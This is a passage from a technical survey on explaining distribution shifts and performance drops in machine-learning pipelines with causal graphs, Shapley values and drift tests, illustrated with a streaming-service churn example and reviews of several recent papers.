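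If the test misses a change in a mechanism, the later calculations will attribute none of the shift to that mechanism. For example, if the rate rose from 40% to 50% but the test missed it, the pooled estimate is 45% in both windows. When a p-value is close to the threshold, it is worth doing the calculations with both the pooled estimate and separate estimates for each window.

### Measuring the change in each mechanism

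The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives each change a size. Write P for the reference distribution and Q for the current one. For a variable with separate values x,

D(Q ‖ P) = Σx Q(x) · log(Q(x) / P(x))

This is the average amount, in logarithms, by which the current distribution makes the current data more likely than the reference distribution does. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Because the joint distribution is a product of mechanisms, its logarithm is a sum, and Budhathoki and colleagues use this to split the divergence between the joint distributions into one term per mechanism:

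D(Q ‖ P) = Σj D(Q(Xj | PAj) ‖ P(Xj | PAj))

Each term on the right compares the two versions of a mechanism for every combination of its direct causes' values, then averages the results, weighting each by how often that combination currently occurs.

In the chain of three variables, the term for recorded activity is 0.6 · log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.8) = 0.38, using natural logarithms, and the other two terms are zero. Calculating the divergence of each variable separately gives 0.38 for recorded activity, 0.27 for flags and 0.20 for discounts, so the single change in recorded activity shows up in all three variables.

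The terms measure how different the data look, not how much harm the change causes. The average is weighted by current frequencies, so a badly broken rule that now applies to few people gets a small term. Swapping the reference and current windows also changes the result, here from 0.38 to 0.33. Budhathoki and colleagues prefer to evaluate new data under the old model, as the formula does. The divergence is then infinite if the current window contains a value that had zero probability in the reference window, such as a new payment code. The divergence is also hard to estimate when there are many variables.

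Engineers often want to explain a change in just one variable, such as the number of discounts, but the sum doesn't work for that. Suppose the join fails and, to stay within budget, the service cuts the share of flagged subscribers who get a discount from 80% to 31.4%. It still sends discounts to 17.6% of all subscribers, so the divergence for discounts is zero, but the terms for the two changed mechanisms are 0.38 and 0.31. These terms are never negative, so they can't cancel out the way the effects of two changes on a single variable can. Dividing the change in one variable among the mechanisms requires a different method, usually Shapley values.

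### Finding one fault with fewer tests

If only one mechanism changed, an engineer who knows the graph may not have to test them all. *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures*, a 2025 paper from Purdue University, uses ordinary drift tests on single variables to narrow the search. It relies on two rules, in which a variable's ancestors are the variables upstream of it:

- If a variable has not shifted, the fault is neither in its own mechanism nor in that of any ancestor.
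- If a variable has shifted, the fault is in its own mechanism or in that of an ancestor.

Take a pipeline of 16 stages in a row, in which the output of stage 16 has shifted because of a fault in stage 11. The engineer tests the output of a stage near the middle of the remaining range each time:

1. Stage 8 has not shifted, so the fault is in stages 9 to 16.
2. Stage 12 has shifted, so it is in stages 9 to 12.
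3. Stage 10 has not shifted, so it is in stage 11 or 12.
4. Stage 11 has shifted, so it is in stage 11.

This takes four tests instead of 16, and a thousand stages would take ten. The paper shows that the same search on any graph is equivalent to a known puzzle, interactive graph search, in which a player looks for a hidden node by asking whether it can be reached from nodes of her choice. In the worst case, the number of tests grows in proportion to

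log2 n + d · log1+d n

where n is the number of variables, d is the largest number of direct causes that any variable has, and the subscripts 2 and 1+d are the bases of the logarithms. No method that uses only drift tests on single variables can do fundamentally better. The saving depends on the graph's shape. If 15 separate features all feed directly into one score, an unshifted feature rules out only itself, and the engineer may have to test all 15.

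The second rule fails when there are two faults. If stages 5 and 11 are both broken, stage 8 has shifted, so the engineer discards stages 9 to 16 and finds only stage 5. To find the other fault, she can repair stage 5, rerun the pipeline on stored inputs and search again, or run conditional tests on the 11 later stages. In a branching pipeline, she would discard a second broken branch after finding a shifted stage on the first. The first rule still holds with several faults unless their effects cancel, as when one stage doubles a count and a later one halves it.

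Even with one fault, a single wrong test result sends the search into the wrong half. If each test is correct 95% of the time, four in a row are all correct only 81% of the time. In the paper's simulations, the accuracy of this search fell sharply as the graphs grew, even with the true graph, 10,000 rows from normal operation and 1,000 from after the failure. The search makes most sense when each test takes a lot of work, for instance because someone has to recover an old table by hand. A conditional test, which here would compare stage 11's output given stage 10's, is a useful check on the result.

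### Learning the graph from normal data

The Purdue paper also covers multiple faults and partly known graphs. Its main practical suggestion is to learn the graph before a failure, when there is plenty of data and time. Data from before the failure can often show that two variables, X and Y, are directly linked but not which one causes the other. The failure may then reveal the direction. If only Y has shifted, X must cause Y, because otherwise the shift would have reached X too.

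The paper's algorithm, RCG, uses this reasoning to work out the direction of more of the links. It then measures how strongly each variable still depends on the window label given all the variable's possible direct causes, and ranks the variables by the result. This takes one conditional measurement per variable. The method allows for more than one fault, but assumes that the graph leaves out no common causes and that no effects cancel exactly.

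In simulations with 100 variables, RCG ranked the true cause first 78% of the time, compared with 73% for RCD, an earlier method that doesn't use a graph learned in advance. On Sock-shop, a demonstration web shop with 13 small services, the experimenters overloaded the processor of one service at a time. RCG ranked the right service first in 77% of cases when it used the shop's own record of which service calls which, but in only 66% or 50%, depending on the settings, when it learned the graph from data. BARO, which uses no graph and compares values after the failure with their median before it, ranked the right service first in every case.

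In its simplest setting, RCG did better overall than BARO on four real outages at a company in 2024, reversing the Sock-shop result. RCG ranked the true cause first twice, fifth once and seventh once, while BARO ranked it sixth, eighth and ninth, and missed it once. The paper suggests that BARO may be overfitted to Sock-shop. Four outages are too few to settle which method is better, but they show that a perfect score on a demonstration system can be a poor guide to performance on real outages. Versions of RCG that learned the graph from larger sets of variables missed some of the causes that the simplest version found.

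### Treating time as a variable

Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, learn the graph from data collected before and after the change. They add time as a variable, which has the same role as the label A, and run the PC algorithm. This standard method starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link when it finds the pair independent given some of the others. Nothing causes time, so any arrow between time and another variable must point away from time. They prove that the direct effects of time are the smallest set of variables whose mechanisms one would have to change to recreate the data of any earlier period.

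They tested this on data generated from models of two public datasets, one on adult incomes and one on Portuguese school students, with a sudden change in a known mechanism. In one scenario, more women took jobs in science and technology, and the method linked time to occupation in nine runs out of ten. In another, inflation changed three variables, and the method found all three in eight runs. In the student data, finding what changed was easier than finding the whole graph. The PC algorithm recovered only 8 of the original graph's 26 arrows and reversed 16, yet in a scenario where girls joined a support programme, it identified school support as the only changed variable in all ten runs.

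These changes were strong and abrupt, and the data were generated from a causal graph, so the method's assumptions largely held by design. Pipelines often violate one of these assumptions by storing the same value twice. If the activity feature has an exact copy in another table, each column makes the other redundant, and the algorithm can remove the links from time to both and report no change in either. Someone has to merge such columns before running the algorithm.

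### Adding the prediction error to the graph

*Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis* (Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues, 2024) presents CD-RCA, a method for explaining a model's unusually large prediction errors. It learns a graph of the inputs, the outcome and the prediction error, and fits an equation with a random noise term to each variable. To explain an error, it replaces the noise in different variables with typical values, measures how far the error returns to normal, and combines the results using Shapley values. Because CD-RCA explains one bad prediction at a time, an engineer investigating a shift between two windows would have to run it on many bad predictions and look for a common cause.

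One simulation disturbed an input, X1, that affected the outcome through another input, X2. CD-RCA usually ranked X1 as the main cause, while most of the five non-causal methods ranked X2, the best predictor of the outcome, first. CD-RCA was less reliable when the disturbance was small compared with ordinary noise or when the disturbed variable had almost no overall effect on the outcome.

Yokoyama and colleagues also tested the effect of a wrong graph by adding one to three false arrows to a graph of four variables. Accuracy was 66%, 85% or 99%, depending on the size of the disturbance, and the number of false arrows made almost no difference. This is a mild test, because with enough data a method can learn that an extra arrow has no effect. The experiment didn't include missing or reversed arrows, which are more dangerous.

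The test on real data covered the five largest errors in forecasts of water flow into a Japanese dam. CD-RCA mostly attributed these errors to two upstream measuring points, which is plausible, but the true causes were unknown. CD-RCA also assumes no hidden common causes, which would be hard to guarantee for rainfall or subscribers.

### Using the order of the changes

With no graph at all, the timing of the changes may offer a clue. Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free root cause analysis*, look for the data stream that changed first and return a set of candidates that contains it with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Their method, CROC, works as follows:

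1. Propose a time of change for every stream.
2. Shuffle each stream's observations before its proposed time among themselves, and do the same for those after it. If the proposed times are right, shuffling makes no difference to the distribution of the data.
3. Score how well the proposed times fit the real data and many shuffled copies. The p-value is the share of copies that score no higher than the real data.
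4. For each stream, take the largest p-value among all proposals in which that stream changes first. Keep the stream as a candidate if this exceeds 10%.

The guarantee holds for any sample size and any distributions, and a poor score only makes the set larger. In a simulation with ten streams of 80 observations, the method isolated the right stream when the changes were moderate, and kept several streams, including the right one, when they were weak. In another test, five streams of images of handwritten digits became noisy, one of them earlier and more faintly than the others. The set contained the right stream, but another stream had the largest p-value, so an engineer who picked the top candidate would have been wrong.

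The assumptions are harder to meet in a pipeline. The streams must be independent of one another, the order of observations must not matter except at the change, and one stream must change before all the others. Weekly cycles make the order matter unless someone removes them. A failed join can alter the daily count, the risk score and the discount in the same overnight run, so none of them changes first. Hore and Ramdas offer a version for dependent streams, but it gives larger sets unless the engineer knows which streams are independent. They also describe the earliest change as a proxy for the cause. If an unrecorded outage affects listening today and complaints tomorrow, listening changes first but doesn't cause the complaints.

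### Training a classifier on injected faults

In his master's thesis, *Metadata-Centric Root-Cause Modeling of Machine-Learning Performance Degradation Using Synthetic Data Corruption*, Munnik (2026) treats diagnosis as a prediction problem. He damaged batches of 128 rows from a public fraud dataset by deleting values, adding noise, inserting extreme values, or shifting and shuffling the data. He summarised each batch in 210 statistics and trained classifiers to identify which of these four types of damage it contained.

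The better classifier, XGBoost, had an average F2 score of 0.95, compared with 0.50 for guessing faults at random at the right frequencies. F2 penalises missed faults more than false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. XGBoost identified the exact combination of faults in 78% of batches. Missing values and shifts were easy to recognise, but noise and extreme values were much harder when they affected less than about a tenth of the data or occurred with other faults.

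The classifier identifies a type of damage but not the table or job that caused it, so someone still has to trace the fault. Its training data also contained no real changes in behaviour. The "shift" category consists of artificial damage such as shuffled values and altered dates, and the classifier might well give a real fall in listening the same label. Munnik used one dataset and no real incidents, so the scores measure how well the classifier recognises faults like those he injected. A company with a good record of past incidents could test whether the classifier also recognises faults in its own pipeline.

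## Dividing a shift in inputs or predictions among its causes

Once the tests have shown which mechanisms changed, an engineer usually wants to know how much each one affected the metric that triggered the alert. Suppose the metric is the streaming service's average weekly plays per subscriber, which has fallen from 18 to 16. Young users were 40% of subscribers and averaged 30 plays in the reference window, but are 60% of subscribers and average 20 plays in the current one. Everyone else averages 10 plays in both windows. The graph has a single arrow, age group → plays, and its two mechanisms, the mix of users P(age group) and their behaviour P(plays | age group), have both changed.

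To separate the two, switch one mechanism to its new version and keep the other as it was. With the new mix and the old behaviour, the average would be 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22. With the old mix and the new behaviour, it would be 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14. The effect of each switch depends on whether the other has already happened:

| Order of switching | Effect of mix | Effect of behaviour | Total |
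|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, then behaviour | 22 − 18 = +4 | 16 − 22 = −6 | −2 |
| Behaviour, then mix | 16 − 14 = +2 | 14 − 18 = −4 | −2 |
| Average of both orders | +3 | −5 | −2 |

A loss of 10 plays per young user lowers the overall average by 4 when young users are 40% of the base, and by 6 when they are 60%. The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a group's winnings among its players. The overall fall of 2 plays, which a monitor might ignore, combines a fall of 5 from the loss of plays per young user with a rise of 3 from the arrival of more young users.

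### The calculation for any graph

Budhathoki and colleagues apply the same idea to a graph with n mechanisms. The target can be any variable in the graph, such as a model input or prediction.

1. Fit each mechanism separately in the two windows. If the test found no change in a mechanism, fit it once on the pooled data.
2. Choose a set T of mechanisms to switch. Take the new version of each mechanism in T and the old version of the others, and multiply them to get a joint distribution.
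3. Calculate the target's mean, or another summary, under that distribution. Call the result v(T). This usually means simulating rows in the order of the arrows.
4. Do the same for every possible set T, and average each mechanism's effect over all orders.

The average for mechanism j is

φj = Σ [ |T|! · (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) )

where the sum runs over every set T that does not contain j, and |T| is the number of mechanisms in T. The last bracket is the effect of switching j after those in T. The fraction in front is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the mechanisms in T come before j. With two mechanisms, each fraction is 1/2, as in the table above.

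An engineer doesn't have to fit every mechanism. If the target is a risk score, its mechanism is the model itself, so she can run the model on the simulated rows. She can likewise run the code for any pipeline step if she still has both the old and new versions.

Now suppose that the join between subscribers and plays also starts to fail for a random quarter of subscribers, and the pipeline records zero plays for them. The average recorded number of plays falls from 18 to 12. With three mechanisms, there are eight sets to calculate:

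| Switched to new | Join works | Join fails for 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mix nor behaviour | 18 | 13.5 |
| Mix only | 22 | 16.5 |
| Behaviour only | 14 | 10.5 |
| Mix and behaviour | 16 | 12 |

For the join, the formula gives 1/3 × (−4.5) + 1/6 × (−5.5) + 1/6 × (−3.5) + 1/3 × (−4) = −4.33. Behaviour also gets −4.33, and the mix gets +2.67. Behaviour and the mix had −5 and +3 before, and neither has changed since. Their shares are smaller in size because the broken join now loses a quarter of all plays, which removes a quarter of whatever the other two changes add or take away. The engineer needs the match flag for each row to do this calculation.

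### What the properties guarantee

Shapley values are the only division that satisfies four conditions, each of which has a practical meaning here.

The amounts add up to the total change. A mechanism that makes no difference in any combination gets zero, and leaving it out doesn't alter the other amounts. Leaving out such mechanisms saves a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each mechanism. A graph with 34 mechanisms has about 17 billion combinations, but if only four mechanisms changed, 16 are enough. When too many have changed, software can sample the orders instead of going through them all.

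Two mechanisms that have the same effect in every combination get the same amount. If the target is a sum, such as music plays plus podcast plays, each mechanism's amounts for the parts add up to its amount for the whole.

These conditions concern only how the values v(T) are divided. If the graph is wrong or a mechanism fits badly, the amounts will be wrong even though they still add up.

The amounts also depend on the choice of summary. Budhathoki and colleagues allow a median, a variance or a KL divergence in place of the mean. If a fault sets half of all play counts to zero and doubles the rest, its amount is zero when the summary is the mean but large when it is the variance. With the KL divergence, a negative amount means that the mechanism moved the target's distribution back towards the old one.

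The method can also find causes that cancel out and leave the target unchanged. In the earlier example, where the join failed and the service cut back its discounts to stay within budget, the share of subscribers who got a discount was 17.6% in both windows. The failed join alone would have raised it to 44.8%, and the new discount policy alone would have lowered it to 6.9%. The Shapley values are about +19 percentage points for the join and −19 for the policy.

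### Tests against known answers

To check the method, Budhathoki and colleagues simulated a target that was the sum of one to four independent inputs and some noise. They shifted the averages of a random selection of these variables, including the target. Since the effects add up, the correct amount to attribute to each variable is its own shift. They measured the error as the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and correct amounts.

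With 1,000 observations, linear regression had almost no error, whatever the size of the shift. With 500 observations and each shift between 1 and 5, its average error was 0.29. Gradient-boosted trees, a flexible method that combines many small decision trees, did worse. Their error grew with the size of the shift, and more data reduced it, but it never fell to the level of linear regression.

Budhathoki and colleagues explain that the right function is harder to find when more kinds of function are possible. Extrapolation probably matters too. To estimate how the old mechanism would respond to the new inputs, the model has to predict for values that may be absent from the reference window, and boosted trees give roughly the same prediction for everything beyond the range of their training data. Linear regression continues the line, which was correct here because the simulated relationships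 were linear. The simulation also can't test whether averaging over orders is a good idea, because the order makes no difference when effects add.

Their case study used US census data from 1994 to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000 a year. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. They attributed almost all of the gap to differences in occupation between men and women with the same education.

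### Objections from two of the method's authors

Dominik Janzing and Patrick Blöbaum, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, also co-wrote a critique of it. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, 2026) tried to use the method at Amazon to explain changes in sales metrics such as revenue, page views and conversion rate (the share of views that lead to a purchase).

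They had to compare whole years because month-to-month comparisons, with only about 30 daily observations per window, gave unstable results. In their simulations, the method ranked the true causes correctly with 100 observations per window, even when the relationships between variables were weak, but did not find them with 30. A streaming service with a row for every subscriber has more observations, but ordinary day-to-day variation still limits what it can learn from a short window.

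Computing time was another problem. For a graph of 34 variables and a year of daily data, a single set of estimates took minutes, and confidence intervals took more than ten minutes. That is too slow for a dashboard that has to show results immediately, but it would add little time to a diagnosis that now takes an engineer several days. Although the exact calculation guarantees that the amounts add up exactly to the observed change, Zhou and colleagues found that the estimated amounts usually don't, because each fitted mechanism leaves some noise unexplained.

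The method failed when the graph was wrong. In one test, some arrows in the assumed graph were reversed, and the method missed price, the only true cause, and named several false ones. In another, the graph left out the arrows between the causes of revenue, and the method again picked the wrong causes. Missing and reversed arrows thus appear to be more serious than the extra ones Yokoyama and colleagues tested. A check in DoWhy, a Python library for causal analysis, did not reject the second graph, and no check of that kind can reject a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables.

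Zhou and colleagues' most fundamental objection is to the averaging itself. They argue that if price affects how many units people buy, the contribution of units should be calculated with the price already at its new level. Shapley values give half the weight to an order in which units change first, which Zhou and colleagues consider impossible. In their simulations, the amounts differed from what they regard as the true ones even with the correct graph, and raising the sample from 100 to 1,000 did not help.

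If we follow the arrow from age group to plays in the same way, we have to change the mix first. That gives +4 for the mix and −6 for behaviour, instead of +3 and −5.

But the arrow shows only that plays depend on age, not which mechanism changed first. Young users may have begun to listen less in March, before the new ones arrived in April. Each mechanism can change without the other, so the service's average could have been either 14 or 22.

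The better argument for a fixed order is that its amounts are easier to interpret. If young users went back to their old habits now, the average would rise by 6, from 16 to 22. If their habits had changed without any change in the mix, the average would have fallen by 4. The Shapley value of −5 is the average of the habit change's effects in these two cases, −6 and −4, so it doesn't predict the result of either.

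### A fixed order for sales metrics

The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose starts from a common business practice, which is to break a metric into a tree of sums, products and weighted averages. This takes about a second and needs no statistical model. For an average over groups, it counts a group's change in share as

(new share − old share) × (group's old average − old overall average)

and its change in behaviour as

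(new average − old average) × new share

In the example, the larger share of young users contributes 0.2 × (30 − 18) = +2.4, and the smaller share of other users contributes −0.2 × (10 − 18) = +1.6. The change in young users' behaviour contributes −10 × 0.6 = −6. These amounts match the fixed-order ones, except that the +4 for the mix is divided between the two groups.

Such a tree can mislead because it treats its branches as unrelated. Suppose the service sells 100 new subscriptions a day at $10, and each dollar off the price normally brings in 10 more. If it cuts the price to $8 and sells only 110, revenue falls from $1,000 to $880 a day. The tree attributes +$80 to the extra 10 subscriptions and −$200 to the lower price. But the service should have sold 120 at $8, so demand has weakened.

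Zhou and colleagues correct for this by adding an arrow from price to sales. They estimate from the reference window how sales depend on price, and call this function f0. They then calculate the contribution of sales as

(1/J) · Σ [ nj − f0(pj) ] · pj

where J is the number of days in the current window, and nj and pj are the sales and price on day j. This is the revenue from the sales that the new price doesn't explain. Here it is (110 − 120) × 8 = −80. The remaining −40 belongs to the price, which lost $200 on the original 100 subscriptions but earned $160 by attracting 20 more.

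| Division of the −$120 | Price | Demand at a given price |
|---|---|---|
| Tree without the added arrow | −200 | +80 |
| Fixed order, price first | −40 | −80 |
| Shapley values | −30 | −90 |

The last row assumes that demand has fallen by 10 a day at every price. The two causal methods give nearly the same results, and both differ greatly from the plain tree, so adding the missing arrow changes the results far more here than choosing between averaging and a fixed order.

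Zhou and colleagues tested the remedy in four simulations of price, units and revenue, with 100 observations in each window. When only the price changed, the plain tree wrongly identified units as a cause, while both causal methods came close to the true amounts. When price and units both changed, the fixed order came closest. However, they define the true amounts as those given by the fixed order, so this result shows that their formula estimates what they intended, not that Shapley values measure something less useful.

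They also deployed the method on more than 130 metrics. For one seller it took 1.6 seconds on a laptop, about 400 times faster than the 2021 method in a similar setup. Nobody knows the true causes of that seller's change in revenue, so the deployment is evidence only of the method's speed and convenience.

All of these data are sales metrics, more than 95% of which break down into sums and products. A risk score usually can't be broken down this way. The streaming service could use the method for total plays, which is the number of subscribers times the average plays per subscriber, but not for the output of a model that combines dozens of features in complicated ways.

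### When averaging is the better choice

Often there is no causal order to follow. For example, an outage and a rival's advertising campaign can both reduce listening without either causing the other. Zhou and colleagues simulated a case similar to the example of young users, where one group's share and its average price rose independently. They concluded that neither way of dividing the change was better, because no single order was correct.

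Even when the graph seems to give an order, that order may depend on how someone drew the graph. In the example with three changes, if the join is part of the mechanism that turns true plays into recorded plays, it comes last, and the amounts are +4 for the mix, −6 for behaviour and −4 for the join. If the engineer instead draws the match flag as a separate variable with no causes of its own, the join could just as well come first, and the amounts are then +3 for the mix and −4.5 each for behaviour and the join. Behaviour seems to cause a larger decrease than the join in the first drawing and an equal one in the second, although the Shapley values are the same in both.

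Averaging over the orders also prevents either team involved from choosing the order that suits it. The join accounts for between 3.5 and 5.5 lost plays depending on the order, so the data engineers responsible for it might prefer one order and the team that runs the app another.

The smallest and largest effects of each mechanism are worth calculating as well as the average. In the two-mechanism example, behaviour has the larger effect in either order, so an engineer can investigate it first without choosing an order. If the ranking depends on the order, she should say so in her report.

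### Estimating averages that nobody observed

Shapley values and fixed orders both rely on averages that never occurred, such as the 22 plays for the new mix with the old behaviour. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) combines two older methods to estimate these averages more reliably.

One is regression, which estimates from the reference window how plays depend on age, then averages the predictions over current subscribers. This gives 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22. The other is importance weighting, which reweights reference observations so that they resemble the current distribution. Each young subscriber in the reference window gets a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each of the others gets 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67. The weighted average of their plays is also 22.

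The combined estimate is

E_new[g(X)] + E_old[a(X) · (Y − g(X))]

where X is the age group, Y the number of plays, g the regression's prediction and a the weight. The subscripts show which window to average over. Suppose the regression wrongly predicts 25 plays for young users. The first part is then only 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 10 = 19. But in the reference window, the regression is 5 plays too low for young users, and the weighted average of its errors is 0.4 × 1.5 × 5 = 3. Adding this brings the estimate back to 22. If instead the regression is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero and the bad weights do no harm.

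With more variables, the method needs a series of regressions, each with its own weights, and at each step either the regression or the weights can be wrong. An engineer can get the weights by training a classifier to predict which window a row comes from. A row that looks much more like the current window than the reference window gets a high weight.

In simulations where either the regressions or the weights left out an important term, the combined method did as well as the separate method that was correct. When both left it out, the errors were much larger. With neural networks and boosted trees, the combined method generally matched or beat the better of the two separate methods. It provides confidence intervals, which help an engineer decide whether an amount of −0.4 plays is worth investigating.

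The method needs only an order in which causes come before effects, not every arrow in the graph. It can produce either Shapley values or the amounts for a fixed order, which requires far fewer estimates. Like the conditional tests, it needs similar rows in both windows, or there is nothing to reweight. It also assumes that no unrecorded variable, such as an outage, changed between the windows and affected both the inputs and the outcome.

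Quintas-Martinez and colleagues applied it to the wages of about 32,500 American workers in 2015, using the same graph as the 2021 income study. Women earned $7.91 an hour less than men. Most of the gap came from differences in pay between men and women with the same education and occupation, whereas the 2021 study attributed it to differences in occupation. The results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the two studies used data from different decades and different measures of income. Neither result can be checked against a known answer.

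In the 2015 study, the amount attributed to wages given education and occupation also includes the effects of anything the graph leaves out, such as discrimination or years of experience. Similarly, an outage, a price rise and a worse recommendation system would all count as "behaviour" in the amount attributed to plays given age group, unless the graph has a variable for each.

### Amounts for arrows

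An outage can make subscribers leave because it annoys them or because they get out of the habit of listening. A single amount for the outage doesn't show how much of its effect took each route. *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) proposed recursive Shapley values, which assign amounts to arrows. The method first divides the total effect among the variables at the top of the graph. It then divides each variable's amount among its outgoing arrows, based on how much less the variable would have received if an arrow had kept transmitting the old value. The total entering a variable always equals the total leaving it.

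Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, give an example in which a variable rises from 0 to 1 and raises the outcome by 10. Of that increase, 5 comes through the direct arrow, and 2 and 3 come through routes that pass through two other variables. They also show why older methods fall short when routes interact. Suppose an outage makes a subscriber leave only if it both annoys her and breaks her habit. Neither route has an effect alone, so the usual definitions of direct and indirect effects assign zero to both, even though she left. Recursive Shapley values assign half of the effect to each route.

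The method compares old and new values of the variables at the top of the graph and assumes that every mechanism stays the same, so it can't directly divide a shift among changed mechanisms. A system map can partly get around this limit. If the map includes join success as a modulator, a failed join changes that variable's value, and the method can trace how much this change contributes, through the activity feature, to the shift in the risk score. Nobody seems to have tried this on a real pipeline.

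*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) also assigns amounts to the arrows in a causal graph, but to explain why a model's prediction for one case differs from its prediction for a baseline case. The method was tested on a model that predicted survival, using data from a health survey of 9,932 people. In one comparison, a method that ignored the links between features gave age too little importance because it missed age's effect through blood pressure. Another method, which used correlations instead of causal links, made being older look protective. Shapley Flow showed both the direct effect of age and its effect through blood pressure.

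It needs a complete causal graph of the model's inputs, and Wang and colleagues call the one they drew for the survey an oversimplification. The streaming service could use it to explain why one subscriber's risk score is unusually high. Like recursive Shapley values, it doesn't show which mechanism changed between two windows.

### Amounts for subgroups, without a causal graph

Many teams have no causal graph. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses subgroups of a model's inputs to explain a change in its average prediction. In its example of a loan-approval model, the explanation might be changes in the share of applicants who have a job and the share of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000.

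The subgroups come from a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. If the model is a decision tree, its average prediction depends only on the share of cases for which the answer is yes at each question. ShapShift switches these shares from their old to their new values in every combination and calculates their Shapley values, which together account for the whole change. For a model made of many trees, it analyses each tree and picks the one that explains the most. For other models, such as neural networks, it builds a new tree. In these last two cases, it also reports how much of the change the tree leaves unexplained.

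How much of the change is explained depends heavily on how the new tree is grown. For a neural network that predicted diabetes, a tree grown in the usual way left 73% of the change unexplained, while one grown to minimise the unexplained part left 8%. Bewley and colleagues then tested the method on 250 shifts between US states and years in census data. For every type of model, an average of less than 6% of the change remained unexplained, with only seven subgroup shares in each explanation. The amount attributed to each share also closely matched the change in the average prediction when they reweighted the data to change that share alone.

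These results show that the subgroups account for the change in predictions, but not why the subgroups changed. If a join fails, ShapShift might attribute the rise in average risk to a larger share of subscribers with no recorded plays, and its output would be the same if people had really stopped listening. The result can still help a team decide where to look, especially if the team now searches customer groups by hand.

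### Choosing among the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it divides | What gets an amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budhathoki and colleagues | a causal graph and data from both windows | a change in any summary of one variable | each mechanism |
| Zhou and colleagues | a metric built from sums and products, and the order of any linked causes | a change in that metric | each component or subgroup |
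| Quintas-Martinez and colleagues | a causal order and similar rows in both windows | a change in an average | each mechanism, with a confidence interval |
| Singal and colleagues | a known graph and fixed mechanisms | the effect of new values at the top of the graph | each arrow |
| Wang and colleagues | a complete causal graph of the model's inputs | the difference between two predictions | each arrow |
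| Bewley and colleagues | the model and its inputs in both windows | a change in the average prediction | each subgroup share, plus an unexplained part |

For a shift between two windows, an engineer with a reasonable graph can start with the 2021 method or its multiply-robust version, both available in DoWhy. Blöbaum, Götz and colleagues (2024) describe the library's causal-graph tools, which let users draw a graph, fit its mechanisms and request an attribution in a few lines of code. The *Root-Cause Analysis and Explanation* page of DoWhy's user guide covers attributing a change between two datasets and explaining single unusual rows.

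`gcm.distribution_change` implements the 2021 method, and `gcm.distribution_change_robust` implements the multiply-robust version. According to *DoWhy Tutorial 13*, both take the old data, the new data, the target and a causal model. In DoWhy's *Root causes of changes in a supply chain*, which compares two weeks of orders, the user also supplies a function that subtracts the old mean from the new one. An engineer who wants to explain a fall in plays should do the same, so that each change's contribution is measured in plays and its sign shows whether it raised or lowered the average.

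## Dividing a drop in performance among its causes

An engineer who knows why plays or risk scores changed may still not know why the model's predictions got worse. Leest and colleagues point out that lineage records can help engineers find the component at fault, but don't show its effect on the model.

The size of a shift in the inputs does not determine how much accuracy falls. Suppose the service predicts that subscribers will leave if they had no plays in the past week and stay otherwise. If a promotion doubles every listener's plays, the average doubles, but subscribers with no plays still have none, so every prediction stays the same. Now suppose instead that 10% of subscribers played exactly one song, and a code change turns their count into zero. The average falls by only 0.1 plays, but the service now predicts that all of these subscribers will leave. If 95% of them stay, accuracy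 falls by 9 percentage points.

How much a shift affects performance also depends on the model. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, trained two neural networks on images of coloured digits in which the colour usually matched the label. One network relied on the colour, while the other was trained with a method that discourages such shortcuts. When the researchers changed how often colour and label matched, the first network's accuracy changed a lot, but the second's barely changed.

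### Worse scores from a correct model

We measure performance with a loss, a number for how wrong each prediction is. For a predicted probability, a common loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the subscriber leaves and 0 if they stay. The average of these losses is the Brier score, and lower is better.

In the running example, the model predicts a 40% risk of leaving for inactive subscribers and 5% for active ones. Its Brier score is 0.086 in the reference window, 0.163 if listening really falls, and 0.135 if the join fails. The score is worst when listening really falls, even though the predicted risks are still exactly right. There are then three times as many inactive subscribers, who are hard to predict because 40% of them leave and activity doesn't show which ones. No model with the same inputs could do better in that case. If the join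 fails, repairing it would bring the score back to 0.086.

### Reweighting old observations

Zhang and colleagues divide a rise in loss among the mechanisms of a causal graph. They treat the mechanisms as players in a game, where the value of a set of mechanisms is the change in average loss when only those mechanisms change and the model stays the same. The Shapley formula from the previous section uses these values to calculate each mechanism's contribution to the rise.

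To estimate the values, they apply importance weighting to the losses in the reference window, so that its rows resemble a window in which only the chosen mechanisms have changed. With P for the reference distribution and Q for the current one, mechanism j gives each row the weight

wj = Q(xj | paj) / P(xj | paj)

where xj is the row's value of the variable and paj the values of its direct causes. For a set T of mechanisms, the weights multiply:

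v(T) = E_old[ (Πj∈T wj) · loss ] − E_old[ loss ]

If the share of inactive subscribers rises from 20% to 60%, each inactive row gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each active row gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The average loss is 0.24 for inactive subscribers and 0.0475 for active ones, so the weighted average is 3 × 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.163, as above.

With many variables, these ratios are hard to estimate directly, so Zhang and colleagues get them from classifiers, as the multiply-robust method does. Let c be the predicted probability that a row comes from the current window. Then

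wj = [ c(xj, paj) / (1 − c(xj, paj)) ] ÷ [ c(paj) / (1 − c(paj)) ]

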